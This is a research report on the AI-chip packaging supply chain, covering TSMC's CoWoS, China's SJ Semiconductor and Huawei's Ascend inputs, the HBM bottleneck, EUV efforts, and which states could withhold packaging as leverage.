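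There are also reasons to expect Japan's hold to weaken. Coating film and melting glass are old industries, and companies in several countries already know a good deal about both. Nittobo is training a potential competitor, Nan Ya Plastics, which will weave 20% of Nittobo's specialty cloth by 2027, according to TrendForce. But Nittobo is keeping the glass recipe and the furnaces, which are harder to copy than the weaving.

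Glass-core substrates could hurt Nittobo more because they need no woven cloth. SEMI and GNC (2026) describe them as a promising candidate for the next generation of packages. *JNTC-TOPPAN glass substrate push signals AI packaging supply-chain shift* (Yu, 2026) reports that they are getting closer to commercial use, but they still have to overcome the yield problems described earlier. They would leave Ajinomoto's position largely intact, because a glass core still needs insulating film between its copper layers.

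A buyer who lost all access to T-glass could use ordinary glass and make the package smaller. If the switch increased the mismatch in expansion by half, and bending rose in proportion, then by *Floorplet*'s formula a package about a fifth narrower would bend no more than the original. It would have a third less area, which a buyer with no other choice could accept. Film has no fallback this simple, because every high-end substrate needs it, whatever the size.

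Some of the upstream suppliers are in Taiwan. Unimicron, Kinsus and Nan Ya PCB make substrates there, Nittobo makes yarn there, and the most promising new sources of T-glass are Taiwanese companies. A packaging plant in Arizona that wanted to avoid Taiwan would have to buy substrates from Ibiden or another maker outside the island, and most of Ibiden's new capacity is already reserved for specific customers. Avoiding Taiwan would also make the plant more dependent on Japan, at least until the late 2020s.

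## Whether China can package its own AI chips

China is the hardest place for advanced packaging to spread. Chinese packagers want much the same film, glass cloth and machines as TSMC, but American export controls limit what they can buy. The controls also cut Chinese chip designers off from TSMC's newest processes and from new foreign HBM.

One Chinese company already sells, in volume, a packaging technology closely related to CoWoS. China is shorter of the dies and memory that go into the package than of the packaging itself.

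### SJ Semiconductor leads in China

SJ Semiconductor, based in Jiangyin, near Shanghai, earned about 85% of mainland China's revenue from interposer packaging in 2024, according to Chen and Li's *核心新股周巡礼系列 9* (2025), a brokerage summary of its prospectus. JCET and SMIC, China's largest foundry, founded the company in 2014. The United States put SJ on a trade blacklist in December 2020, so suppliers need a licence to sell it goods covered by American export rules. SMIC sold its 56% stake the next year for $397 million.

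SJ Semiconductor offers the same three kinds of interposer as TSMC. The table shows the stage each had reached by mid-2026, according to SJ's half-year report, *2026 年半年度报告* (2026).

| SJ's interposer | TSMC's equivalent | Stage | Size or detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon | CoWoS-S | Volume production | Up to about 3 reticles, more than ten dies |
| Copper wiring in polymer | CoWoS-R | Small-scale trial production | Lines 2 micrometres wide |
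| Silicon bridges | CoWoS-L | Whole process validated | 6-reticle version developed |

SJ claims that its silicon-interposer process is in the same generation as the world's best. That is fair if compared with TSMC's CoWoS-S, which stops at 3.3 reticles. But TSMC reached three reticles in 2022 and has made larger packages with silicon bridges since 2024, so SJ is about four years behind in the size it can deliver. SJ has finished developing the process for a six-reticle package, but customers have yet to use it for their chips.

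SJ got some of its know-how by hiring, which controls on machines do not prevent. Its head of research spent more than ten years as a research manager at TSMC, and another senior executive came from Amkor, according to Li's *盛合晶微（688820.SH）新股覆盖研究* (2026).

One customer's share of SJ's sales rose from 41% in 2022 to 74% in the first half of 2025, according to SJ's April 2026 listing announcement, which doesn't name the customer. The press generally assumes it is Huawei, which designs China's best-known accelerators. Other chip designers want access too. When SJ sold shares in Shanghai, its strategic investors included the processor designer Hygon and a subsidiary of the GPU designer MetaX, according to Haiwen & Partners' *关于盛合晶微半导体有限公司（SJ Semiconductor Corporation）首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市之参与战略配售的投资者专项核查的法律意见书* (2026).

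SJ's revenue gives a rough idea of how many wafers it packages. It earned about 1.83 billion yuan (roughly $260 million) from multi-die packaging in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the four big American designers paid about $14,800 per CoWoS wafer in 2025. If SJ charged the same price, it packaged about 3,000 wafers a month, and if it charged half as much, about 6,000. TSMC can package 130,000 a month. SJ's multi-die revenue also includes some stacked packages for phones, so its CoWoS-like output could be lower.

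SJ is expanding quickly. Li reports that the projects it raised money for would add 16,000 wafers per month of multi-die packaging and 4,000 of denser die stacking, each over a three-year investment period. The combined 20,000 wafers per month would exceed TSMC's CoWoS capacity at the end of 2023. SJ also started building two more plants in May and June 2026, each costing about 10 billion yuan ($1.4 billion).

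### JCET, Tongfu and the foundries

JCET, China's largest OSAT, announced in January 2023 that its multi-die process, XDFOI, was in volume production, with packages of up to about 1,500 square millimetres. Tongfu Microelectronics bought control of AMD's packaging plants in Suzhou and Penang in 2016 and still gets about half of its sales from AMD, so it has long experience of mounting large processors on substrates.

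That is only the last stage of CoWoS. According to Li, some packagers that grew out of conventional assembly, a group that includes JCET and Tongfu, mostly do this step when they work on multi-die packages. This description comes from the prospectus of SJ, which competes with them. But if SJ has 85% of the revenue, all other companies in mainland China share the remaining 15%.

SJ's lead may not last. Its listing announcement names JCET, Tongfu and a third packager, Huatian, as firms moving into multi-die packaging, and warns that the industry could end up with too much capacity.

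Two foundries could also contribute. XMC, in Wuhan, makes silicon interposers and bonds wafers together. SMIC could make interposers too, since they need only a 65-nanometre process, but it matters far more as the source of China's processor dies.

Packaging yields are mostly secret, and the only public figure is for Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerator. TrendForce cites a report by CSIS, a Washington think tank, in which industry sources said that about 75% of 910Cs had completed advanced packaging. The wording is ambiguous, but it probably means that one package in four was failing. At that yield, with $10,000 of parts in each package as in the earlier example, a packager would lose $2.5 million of parts for every thousand packages started, compared with $200,000 at TSMC's 98% yield. The 75% figure dates from early 2025, and yields normally improve with practice.

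### Chinese tools and materials

SJ Semiconductor is trying to replace some of its imports. It reports that by mid-2026 it had Chinese grinding and dicing machines in trial production, along with Chinese materials for silicon-interposer packages. It was still validating Chinese consumables for grinding and dicing. Disco dominates grinding and dicing, so they are a sensible place to start. But trial production is some way from running a factory on Chinese machines, and SJ still does part of its buying and selling in yen and euros.

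Chinese makers of bonding machines have made their most visible progress in hybrid bonding, which CoWoS doesn't need. Piotech, a toolmaker in Shenyang, has reported repeat orders for a machine that bonds whole wafers together. SJ has validated its own hybrid-bonding process but does not yet run it in volume. To place dies on an interposer, packagers in China have long bought machines from ASMPT, which is listed in Hong Kong and has factories on the mainland, so they have had less need for a Chinese substitute, and losing ASMPT would hurt them more.

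Ajinomoto reportedly cut supplies of build-up film to China in August, which gives substrate makers more reason to approve a Chinese alternative. Several Chinese firms, including Zhejiang Wazam, have developed rival films and offered them to customers for trials.

Chinese substrate makers can supply the simpler end of the market. Shennan Circuits reported in 2025 that it could mass-produce high-end substrates of up to 20 layers and was developing versions with 22 to 26. Counterpoint gives a range of 20 to more than 40 layers for AI chips, so Shennan's mass-produced substrates only just reach the bottom of it. Older, smaller accelerators need fewer layers than Nvidia's latest, so this gap matters less to Huawei than it would to Nvidia. Foreign companies also make substrates in China, including Austria's AT&S in Chongqing and Taiwan's Nan Ya PCB in Kunshan.

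Material shortages may already be limiting production. SJ Semiconductor describes the "core materials" for multi-die packaging as in tight supply in the first half of 2026, but does not name them.

### What is inside an Ascend chip

TSMC made Huawei's first Ascend 910, which came out in 2019. Its package held eight pieces of silicon: a processor die, a smaller input/output die, four HBM stacks and two blank dies that kept the package mechanically balanced. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020 because of American rules.

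The later 910B has a larger processor die, again with four memory stacks. The 910C puts two 910B dies and eight stacks in one package. Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher, argued in 2025 that each die probably has its own interposer and that the two halves connect only through the substrate. He estimated that the link between them would carry a tenth to a twentieth as much data as the one inside Nvidia's Blackwell. If so, a 910C behaves more like two neighbouring chips than one large processor. It would also be much easier to make, since each interposer would be well under three reticles, a size SJ can manage.

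Much of Huawei's 910C chip came from abroad. TechInsights, a Canadian firm, took apart several 910Cs and found TSMC dies and older HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). TSMC had made the vast majority of 910B and 910C dies, according to SemiAnalysis, as quoted by TechPowerUp.

Huawei got the dies through an intermediary. Analysts believe Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, ordered nearly 3 million of them from TSMC, according to Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*. In a longer version of the Bloomberg story, reposted as *华为昇腾910C芯片被曝使用台积电、三星和SK海力士的先进组件*, TSMC said that the dies TechInsights examined matched ones from an October 2024 analysis and were not newer, and that it had since halted production and shipments.

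A teardown can show who made the dies and memory stacks in the samples examined, but not what share of all 910Cs used foreign parts. These teardowns are also more than a year old. SemiAnalysis expected the stockpiled dies to last through 2025, so accelerators made in late 2026 probably depend much more on SMIC.

The teardowns are good news for China on packaging, though. Huawei held a stock of unpackaged dies, and the 910C went on sale long after TSMC had stopped working for Huawei. Someone other than TSMC therefore did the hundreds of thousands of assemblies that joined Taiwanese processors to Korean memory.

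### Two older dies against one newer die

China's factories can't match TSMC's newest processes, so Chinese chip designers make up some of the difference by using more silicon. Packaging lets them put that silicon in one component.

Suppose a designer wants to use a 7-nanometre process to copy an 800-square-millimetre, 500-watt die made on a 5-nanometre process. TSMC has said that its 5-nanometre process fits 1.8 times as much logic into the same area as its 7-nanometre one, and uses 30% less power at the same speed. The copy therefore needs 1,440 square millimetres, far more than one reticle can pattern, so the designer splits it into two dies of 720 square millimetres each.

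The two dies use 714 watts (500 ÷ 0.7). If 4 terabytes per second cross between them at 0.25 picojoules per bit, the link adds 8 watts. Running the extra 222 watts nonstop for a year costs about $155 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is small compared with the price of an accelerator.

The extra wafers needed are a more serious problem. The table uses the same yield formula as before, with one column assuming that the older process has the same defect density as the newer one and another assuming twice that density. SMIC has to make its 7-nanometre chips without EUV machines, which takes extra steps and creates more chances for defects.

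| | One newer die | Two older dies, same defects | Two older dies, double defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor silicon | 800 mm² | 1,440 mm² | 1,440 mm² |
| Power | 500 W | 722 W | 722 W |
| Fatal defects per cm² | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Dies that work | 45% | 49% | 24% |
| Packaging yield (assumed) | 98% | 95% | 95% |
| Accelerators per wafer | 28.5 | 17.0 | 8.3 |
| Wafers for a million accelerators | 35,000 | 59,000 | 121,000 |

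The older process needs 1.7 times as many wafers if def

rates are equal, and 3.5 times as many if its defect rate is double. Real designs need somewhat fewer, because they include spare circuits and can use a die with a few faults, and because on-chip memory takes up less extra space on an older process than logic does.

Testing the dies before joining them saves a lot of silicon. At the lower defect density, 49% of the 720-square-millimetre dies work, so if the packager joined them in pairs without testing, both dies would work in only 24% of packages.

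Huawei's products use more electricity than the example suggests. SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system with 384 of its 910C chips, had about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's 72-GPU GB200 system but used 2.3 times as much electricity per operation. Huawei had to link over five times as many accelerators, and much of that electricity goes into moving data between them.

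Joining dies does not reduce the memory an accelerator needs. The 910C and Nvidia's B200 each carry eight HBM stacks, but the 910C has about a third of the computing power. A Chinese designer therefore needs about three times as many stacks for the same amount of computing, although the B200's stacks are newer and faster.

### Memory is China's smallest input

As with the world's supply, an input limits China's output of AI chips if having more of it would raise that output. A 910C needs two processor dies, eight memory stacks and room on an interposer for all of them.

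The packaging estimate of 3,000–6,000 wafers per month covers SJ alone. A 910B die and its four memory stacks would need an interposer of roughly 1,400 square millimetres, including the gaps between them. About 37 of these interposers fit on a wafer, enough for 18 accelerators.

Particle.news relays a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned for up to 1.6 million dies across its whole Ascend range in 2026. SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that CXMT, China's main maker of memory chips, could produce about 2 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2026.

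| Input | Estimate for 2026 | 910Cs it would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging, SJ only | 3,000–6,000 wafers a month | 670,000–1.3 million |
| Processor dies | Up to 1.6 million | 800,000 |
| HBM from CXMT | About 2 million stacks | 250,000 |

Memory supply is by far the tightest limit on production, even before counting packages that fail. Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C* also predicted that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would become the bottleneck.

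The memory estimate, however, is the least reliable number in the table. It leaves out Chinese sources other than CXMT and whatever remained of Huawei's stock of foreign HBM, which CSIS thought in early 2025 would last more than a year. In September 2025 Huawei announced that its next accelerator, the Ascend 950, would use HBM of Huawei's own design, but it did not say who would make the memory. Packaging would be a tighter limit than memory only if China had more than 5.4 million HBM stacks a year, 2.7 times what SemiAnalysis expected from CXMT.

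Huawei's own plan suggests that it was counting on extra memory. It aimed to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, according to Particle.news, which would take at least 4.8 million stacks. (If a quarter of packages failed, 600,000 finished chips would also use up exactly 1.6 million dies. That may be a coincidence, since the die figure covers the whole range.)

SJ's accounts also suggest that Chinese chip designers were not short of packaging capacity. In the first half of 2026 the company brought newly installed equipment into use, and depreciation on new capacity helped push up its costs. But its revenue from multi-die packaging grew by only 2.6% from a year earlier, after nearly tripling in 2024. If designers had been waiting for packaging slots, a packager with new machines should have sold much more. SJ also lists limited capacity for advanced chip fabrication among the risks to demand for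 its services.

SJ's sales may have been flat for other reasons. It may have cut its prices, or its biggest customer may have been between two generations of chip or sent orders elsewhere. The shortage of core materials could also have held back sales, in which case packaging was still the limit, but because of its supplies rather than its machines. Still, flat sales while SJ was adding machines are hard to reconcile with a shortage of packaging lines.

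Buying memory abroad is unlikely to get easier. SK Hynix has sold out its HBM through 2029, according to TechInsights' *Sales Inquiries and Assistance for the Huawei Ascend 910C*. Smugglers have fewer stacks to divert when legitimate customers have claimed them all.

Dies are probably the next limit after memory. TechInsights has confirmed that SMIC makes Huawei's Kirin 9030 Pro phone processor on N+3, a newer process than its 7-nanometre one. This is progress, but good yields on phone processors do not guarantee good yields on accelerator dies, which are far larger and therefore much more likely to contain a defect.

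### How much packaging helps against the controls

SJ Semiconductor calls multi-die packaging the most practical way for China to build powerful chips with its own manufacturing processes. Beijing seems to agree, and The Star's *Why SJ Semiconductor matters in China's race to build home-grown AI chips* (2026) describes a turn towards advanced packaging under American restrictions. SJ has an interest in making this argument, but the worked example supports part of it by showing that a designer limited to older processes can combine several dies in one package to build a chip that no factory could print as a single die.

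Huawei's stockpile is better evidence that China can package AI chips. SemiAnalysis estimated it at 2.9 million TSMC dies, enough for 1.45 million 910Cs, or about 1.1 million if a quarter of the packages failed. The export controls came too late to stop Huawei from collecting these dies and Korean memory, and it had them packaged into accelerators in China. Without a packager there, it could have done very little with them.

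Sceptics reply that this worked only while the stock lasted. A new packaging line doesn't produce dies or memory, and joining older dies uses more wafers for each accelerator. On the estimates above, doubling SJ's capacity now would not increase China's output of 910Cs.

The sceptics are right about extra capacity in 2026, but packaging still matters because yield affects how many accelerators China can make from scarce memory. If China has 2 million memory stacks and eight go into each accelerator, it gets 187,500 working accelerators at a 75% packaging yield and 225,000, or 20% more, at 90%. SJ's engineers can therefore raise output by improving yield, even while some of its machines stand idle.

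Packaging skills can also help ease the memory shortage, because HBM is made by thinning memory dies and bonding them into stacks. Reuters reported in 2024 that CXMT had developed HBM samples with Tongfu, and that XMC was building a factory to produce 3,000 HBM wafers a month. A wafer holds roughly 580 HBM-sized dies, enough for 72 stacks of eight. If half of those stacks worked, the factory would make about 1.3 million working stacks a year, enough for another 160,000 910Cs. CXMT and XMC would still have to fabricate good memory dies, but Chinese packagers are already learning to stack them.

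## Whether packaging spreads sooner than fabrication and lithography

China can package accelerators but struggles to get enough of the dies and memory that go into them, which suggests that packaging spreads more easily than the steps around it. But this evidence comes from one country under export controls. A broader test would compare four dates for each technology: when volume production first starts anywhere, when a second firm starts it, when it starts in a second country, and when the leading firm's share falls below half.

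| Technology | First volume | Second firm | Second country | Leader below half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interposer packages of any kind | 2013, TSMC | 2015, ASE with a UMC interposer | 2015, Singapore (interposer only) | Not yet, TSMC about 70% |
| Packages with HBM beside a processor | 2015, ASE with a UMC interposer | 2016, TSMC | 2020 at the latest, South Korea | Not yet, TSMC probably well above 70% |
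| Fabrication, 5 nanometres | 2020, TSMC | 2020, Samsung | 2020, South Korea | Not yet, TSMC about 90% |
| Fabrication, 3 nanometres | 2022, Samsung | 2022, TSMC | 2022, Taiwan | Not yet, TSMC about 90% |
| EUV machines | 2019, ASML | None | None | Not yet, ASML 100% |

On the first three dates, fabrication seems to have spread faster than packaging. Samsung started making 5-nanometre chips in the same year as TSMC, and it announced its first 3-nanometre production six months before TSMC did. Samsung had been developing each generation alongside TSMC for years, so it didn't have to wait and copy. But its early 3-nanometre output was tiny and most big customers stayed with TSMC, so an early first date doesn't necessarily mean that buyers have much of an alternative.

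The last column is more useful to a buyer. Other firms have about 30% of CoWoS-class capacity and about 10% of advanced fabrication, so packaging has spread further, though TSMC still dominates both. (Counting all of Intel's established EMIB lines would already put TSMC below half in packaging.)

Fabrication is also concentrating in fewer companies, while packaging is expanding across several. GlobalFoundries gave up on 7-nanometre chips in 2018, which left TSMC, Samsung and Intel as the only companies outside China pursuing the newest processes. Rapidus wants to join them but has not yet reached volume production. TSMC, ASE, Amkor, Intel, Samsung and SJ Semiconductor all run packaging lines roughly of the CoWoS type, and most are expanding.

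### The technique spread early

TSMC's first CoWoS customer was Xilinx, which made programmable chips for networks and other specialised equipment. Xilinx (2011) announced its first shipments in October 2011, well before volume production. According to TSMC (2013), two of the chips reached volume production in early 2013 and the whole family did in October. CoWoS is usually dated to 2012, which is when TSMC's own chronology places the first customer product.

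The trade magazine PCD&F described even this first product as a partnership between Xilinx, TSMC and Amkor, with TSMC supplying the interposer.

The Xilinx chips had no HBM. AMD's Fiji, the GPU in the Radeon R9 Fury X, was the first volume product to put HBM beside a processor. ASE assembled it without TSMC's packaging. The interposer came from UMC's factory in Singapore, according to UMC's *Through-Silicon-Via technology fuses memory + GPU to enable cutting-edge performance* (2015). TSMC followed in 2016 with Nvidia's GP100, making it the second firm to reach volume in the kind of packaging that AI accelerators now depend on.

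Intel was next, starting high-volume production of EMIB in 2017, according to its *EMIB* (2025). One of the first products joined a programmable chip to four transceiver dies, and *Intel Shows 2.5D FPGA at ISSCC* (Merritt, 2017) presented its packaging as a cheaper alternative to CoWoS. In 2018 Intel used EMIB to connect HBM to an AMD graphics chip inside a laptop processor. Samsung was due to start mass production of Baidu's Kunlun accelerator in early 2020, according to *Samsung Kicks Off Mass Production of AI Chip for Baidu* (Shilov, 2019).

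Within about five years of Fiji, four groups of companies had made packages with HBM, but in small quantities. AMD expected to ship about a million Fiji parts, according to the packaging news site 3D InCites. Fiji's interposer measured roughly 1,000 square millimetres, so about 50 would fit on a wafer, and a million would take 20,000 wafers. Over a year and a half, that is about 1,100 wafers a month, less than 1% of TSMC's capacity today.

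Rivals learnt the technique before there was much of a market for it, but TSMC took most of the growth when AI created one. AMD had spent years building a supply chain that didn't need TSMC's packaging, yet in 2025 it used about 9% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity. Larger packages and the convenience of buying dies and packaging together probably explain much of this. Today's second sources could also decline if customers stop sending them orders.

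### What AMD found difficult

AMD's project took eight years and about 15 prototypes. Tech Design Forum's *Mounting Fiji* reports a talk by Bryan Black, one of the project's leaders, who said the hard part was getting a chain of companies to do unfamiliar jobs together. "I don't think any one challenge was hard," Black said. "It was their interaction." He said the team had expected the hard part to be the vertical wires, the microbumps and attaching the dies.

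About 20 companies and government bodies took part in the project, and some dropped out. Calvin Cheung of ASE, quoted by 3D InCites, recalled that when ASE first met with AMD in 2010, it thought the project would be "another tombstone on the roadside". Two years later, a prototype convinced AMD that the product was feasible, and AMD then cut the cost by about half. Once the design was ready, the first products shipped within six months of the first processor wafer.

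This suggests a latecomer could go much faster than AMD did. The suppliers now exist, their engineers can change employers, and several companies know how to divide the work. Tech Design Forum thought in 2015 that nobody would need seven or eight years again. But Fiji was a small package by today's standards, and AMD was an experienced chip designer with willing suppliers in several countries. A company under sanctions would find it harder to assemble a similar group of suppliers.

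### What a plant costs and how long it takes

A packaging plant is much cheaper than a wafer fab. TSMC's proposed Texas fab campus would cost $22.6 billion, including $14 billion for tools and equipment (Downing, 2026, *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks*). Amkor's Arizona packaging campus should cost $7 billion, Intel spent $3.5 billion on its packaging plant in New Mexico, and SJ Semiconductor's new plants cost about $1.4 billion each. The money for the Texas campus would pay for three Amkor campuses or sixteen SJ plants. These sites differ greatly in size and in what they make, so the ratios are only a rough guide to what a government would have to spend.

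TSMC's 2026 budget allocates 3.5 to 8 times as much to advanced wafer processes as to packaging, testing, mask making and other items combined. TSMC has nearly doubled its CoWoS packaging capacity in a year with part of that smaller share.

Fabs also take longer to build than packaging plants. TSMC announced in December 2022 that it had started building its second Phoenix fab. The structure was complete in 2025, and 张 reports that volume production should start in the third quarter of 2027, almost five years after the announcement. Amkor plans to go from breaking ground to production at its Arizona packaging plant in a little over two years. TSMC's Texas fab, still at the application stage, wouldn't start production until 2031.

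Most of the difference arises before the tools arrive. TSMC had planned to start moving equipment into the second Phoenix fab in the fourth quarter of 2026, so the last stage should take about a year, roughly as long as it seems to have taken at TSMC's packaging plant in Chiayi. The earlier delay may partly reflect TSMC's choices, since a company can leave a finished building empty until it has customers or machines for it.

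TSMC can equip a fab this quickly because it has run the same 3-nanometre process in Taiwan since 2022. A newcomer would have to develop the process first. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in July that it takes five to seven years to develop a new process such as A14, build the capacity and ramp it up. Even if a customer needed only half the five years he gives for taking on a new foundry, that would be longer than the year or more that a designer needs to move its packaging.

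A government that wanted both packaging and fabrication at home could therefore have its packaging plant running years before its fab. Until the fab was running, the packaging plant would depend on imported dies.

### Comparing machines with machines

ASML makes 100% of EUV machines and TSMC has 70% of packaging capacity, but these shares alone don't show that lithography is the tighter chokepoint, because packaging is a production step and an EUV machine is a tool that lasts for years. If TSMC stopped packaging, the supply of accelerators would start to shrink within weeks. Existing fabs could keep working without new ASML machines for as long as they had spare parts and service, though they could not expand.

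An EUV machine is best compared with the grinders, bonders and testers in a packaging plant. At least two companies make each of those tools, and no company controls the supply of packaging tools the way ASML controls the supply of EUV machines.

ASML's EUV machines needed nearly two decades of work before their first commercial use in 2019, and each now costs about $250 million and weighs around 180 tons, according to TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'*. Nikon and Canon, the Japanese companies that used to rival ASML in lithography, never brought an EUV machine to market, even though they had decades of experience, rich customers and no export controls to deal with. Their failure is strong evidence that the machine is hard to make.

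ASML can't expand as fast as packagers can. It planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028, according to Gore-Langton's *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (2026). The two increases would total 69% in two years, whereas TSMC's CoWoS capacity seems to have grown by 86% in 2026 alone. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October that the expansion would not fully meet demand in either year and that some customers were already interested in ordering for 2029 and 2030, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026).

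That shortage also slows the spread of fabrication. A new chipmaker has to compete for machines with TSMC, Samsung and Intel, all of which can order years ahead. A new packager, by contrast, can get most of its tools within a year.

### China's attempts to copy EUV

China's lag in fabrication has so far been only a little longer than its lag in packaging. SMIC's 7-nanometre chips appeared in a Huawei phone in 2023, five years after TSMC began making such chips in volume, and SJ Semiconductor is about four years behind TSMC in package size. SMIC made its chips without EUV by printing the finest layers in several passes on older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Each further step down in size adds more passes and chances for defects, an obstacle of a kind that packaging doesn't face, so the gap in fabrication will probably widen unless China gets EUV.

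According to a Reuters report relayed by TrendForce, China completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025, using parts from older ASML systems. The machine produces EUV light but had not made a working chip as of December 2025. The team included former ASML engineers, some working under false names at a secure site in Shenzhen, and Huawei coordinates the wider effort, which involves thousands of engineers, according to Asia Times. The government wants working chips by 2028, though Reuters' sources thought 2030 more realistic.

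A second project became public in October 2026, when Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, showed a 15-watt EUV light source with a claimed 90% of its parts made in China. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts it three to five years from mass production. ASML's first machines for volume production had sources of about 250 watts so, all else equal, a 15-watt source would take almost 17 times as long to expose each wafer. Even with a better light source, a complete machine would also need extremely precise mirrors and a stage that positions the wafer.

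Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within ten years. Ahn Jin-ho, who specialises in EUV at Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that China's announcements are partly meant to persuade Washington that its controls are pointless. He added that China announced a DUV machine some years ago, but he had yet to hear of anyone using it for mass production.

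China has begun producing its own immersion DUV machines, the most advanced kind of DUV machine, for limited commercial use (Li, 2026, *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*). But the target is five machines a year, compared with 130 at ASML (James, 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*). ASML was selling immersion machines in the mid-2000s, so China is roughly twenty years behind. The same lag from 2019 would put Chinese EUV production in the late 2030s.

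China could well do better than that, because it is spending heavily, has hired people who built the original and knows that the method works. It might also accept slow, expensive machines that no commercial chipmaker would buy. The forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because a laboratory machine could print a few working chips in 2030 and still be years from running reliably in a factory. Only factory use would count as the second-firm date in the table. The mid-2030s seems a reasonable guess for that date, with a wide margin on both sides.

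China benefits from the fact that the machine it has to match isn't changing very quickly. ASML already sells a newer high-NA machine that prints finer detail, but 张 reports that TSMC plans to start using it only in 2030. A good copy of today's standard machine would therefore still be valuable well into the 2030s.

### Where wider packaging weakens control

Making an accelerator requires every step in the supply chain, so a buyer who can find a second packager but no second source of dies still has no accelerator. The spread of packaging helps only buyers whose main constraint was packaging.

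Suppose the world can make enough dies for 100 accelerators and package the same number. TSMC supplies 90 of the die sets and 70 of the packages, and any packager can use any foundry's dies. The table shows how many accelerators the world could still make if TSMC withheld its dies, its packaging or both, first with other companies' current packaging capacity and then with twice as much.

| What TSMC withholds | Others can package 30 | Others can package 60 |
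|---|---|---|
| Packaging only | 30 | 60 |
| Dies only | 10 | 10 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

Doubling outside packaging doubles output in the first row and does not change it in the other two. In practice the first row would start below 30, since outside packagers can't yet handle the largest accelerators, but the pattern would be the same.

By this reasoning, TSMC never controlled packaging as tightly as advanced fabrication across the market as a whole, even when packaging was the input in shortest supply. TSMC's share of packaging peaked at 84% in Morgan Stanley's year-end series, below its share of about 90% in advanced fabrication. A designer that TSMC cut off completely would first have needed a new foundry.

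Some buyers, however, already have dies. Huawei had a stockpile from TSMC, so the spread of packaging made a large difference to it, at least while the stockpile lasted.

Packaging could also be withheld separately from wafers, in which case the first row of the table is the relevant one. This is becoming more plausible as fabs spread. If Taiwan were blockaded, a lack of packaging would stop Phoenix's dies from becoming accelerators, even though TSMC has a larger share of the world's fabrication than of its packaging. The ranking by company is therefore a poor guide to the ranking by place until the Arizona packaging plants open. A packaging plant could be very valuable in Arizona but would achieve little in a country with no dies.

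The other objection is that new package formats could concentrate the work again. This has happened before. Several companies could put HBM beside a processor by 2020, but TSMC still won most of the business as packages grew. The four dates start again with each larger package, and with CoPoS. If Intel raises its output of EMIB-T in 2027 as planned, the second-firm date for very large packages would come only about a year after the first, but the date for the leader's share could be many years away.

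A new packaging format is less of a threat to a state that has lost access to TSMC than to Nvidia, because the old lines keep working. But a designer can't always switch back to an older format at short notice. A designer that has laid out its dies for a fourteen-reticle package may have to change their bumps and wiring to fit a smaller one, and would then need a foundry willing to make the new dies.

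## Which states and firms could withhold packaging

At least 85% of the world's CoWoS-class capacity is in Taiwan, but a plant's location alone doesn't give a government leverage. The government also needs the legal power to give the plant's owner orders, and those orders must affect the customer it wants to cut off.

Political scientists call this kind of leverage weaponized interdependence. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines it as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others. Farrell and Newman (2019) introduced the idea in *Weaponised interdependence*, arguing that global networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs. New users join where others already are, and those at the hubs learn faster because they handle more business.

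A state can use a hub to cut others off (Farrell and Newman's "chokepoint effect") or to watch what passes through it (their "panopticon effect"). To do either, it needs physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that let it use that power. If the hubs are spread over a few states, those states may have to act together.

One example is SWIFT, a messaging service that banks use to arrange payments. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions. Its headquarters are near Brussels, so the United States needs European agreement to cut a country off. Washington could make American internet companies hand over information, but it had no domestic institutions for demanding that they shut other states out.

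Packaging resembles SWIFT in that the main hub is on a friendly government's territory. But a bank that leaves SWIFT has to persuade the banks it deals with to leave too, whereas Microsoft can move a chip to Intel's packaging without asking Nvidia. Farrell and Newman exclude goods with many suppliers from their theory, and packaging could become more like those goods. If it does, leverage over packaging should weaken faster than leverage over payments.

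Farrell and Newman argued against Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who expected such imbalances to shrink as others filled the gaps. The evidence from packaging partly supports both views, since TSMC's share of capacity rose as AI demand took off but has since fallen back.

### Location, ownership and technology

A government can have power over a packaging line because the line is on its territory, because the owner is headquartered there, or because the line uses technology that its laws cover. Different governments can hold these powers over the same line. For example, Amkor's line in Songdo is in South Korea, has an American owner, and needs Japanese materials.

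| State | Packaging lines there | Packagers based there | Technology and inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 85–88% of CoWoS-class capacity | TSMC, ASE, SPIL | Packaging know-how, some substrates |
| United States | Intel in New Mexico, Arizona from 2028 | Intel, Amkor | Chipmaking tools and software |
| Japan | None in volume | None in volume | Film, glass cloth, grinders and saws |
| South Korea | Amkor in Songdo, Samsung | Samsung | Most HBM, some bonding machines |
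| Malaysia | Intel in Penang, nearly complete | None for this work | Little |

Taiwan's authority over TSMC's packaging lines is strongest in Taiwan. If Taipei ordered TSMC to stop packaging for an American customer in Phoenix, the order would conflict with American law, and TSMC would have to disobey one of the two governments. A plant abroad therefore protects a buyer well against a blockade of Taiwan, which would cut off only the plants on the island, but less reliably against an order from Taiwan's government.

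The United States has little CoWoS-class capacity at home, but it claims authority over foreign plants that use American technology. Malaysia is the least able to withhold packaging, because a foreign company owns the one plant that might matter and could use it for other work.

TSMC could also refuse customers on its own initiative, but it earns far more from wafers than from packaging and would risk losing both businesses. It dropped Huawei in 2020 because of American rules.

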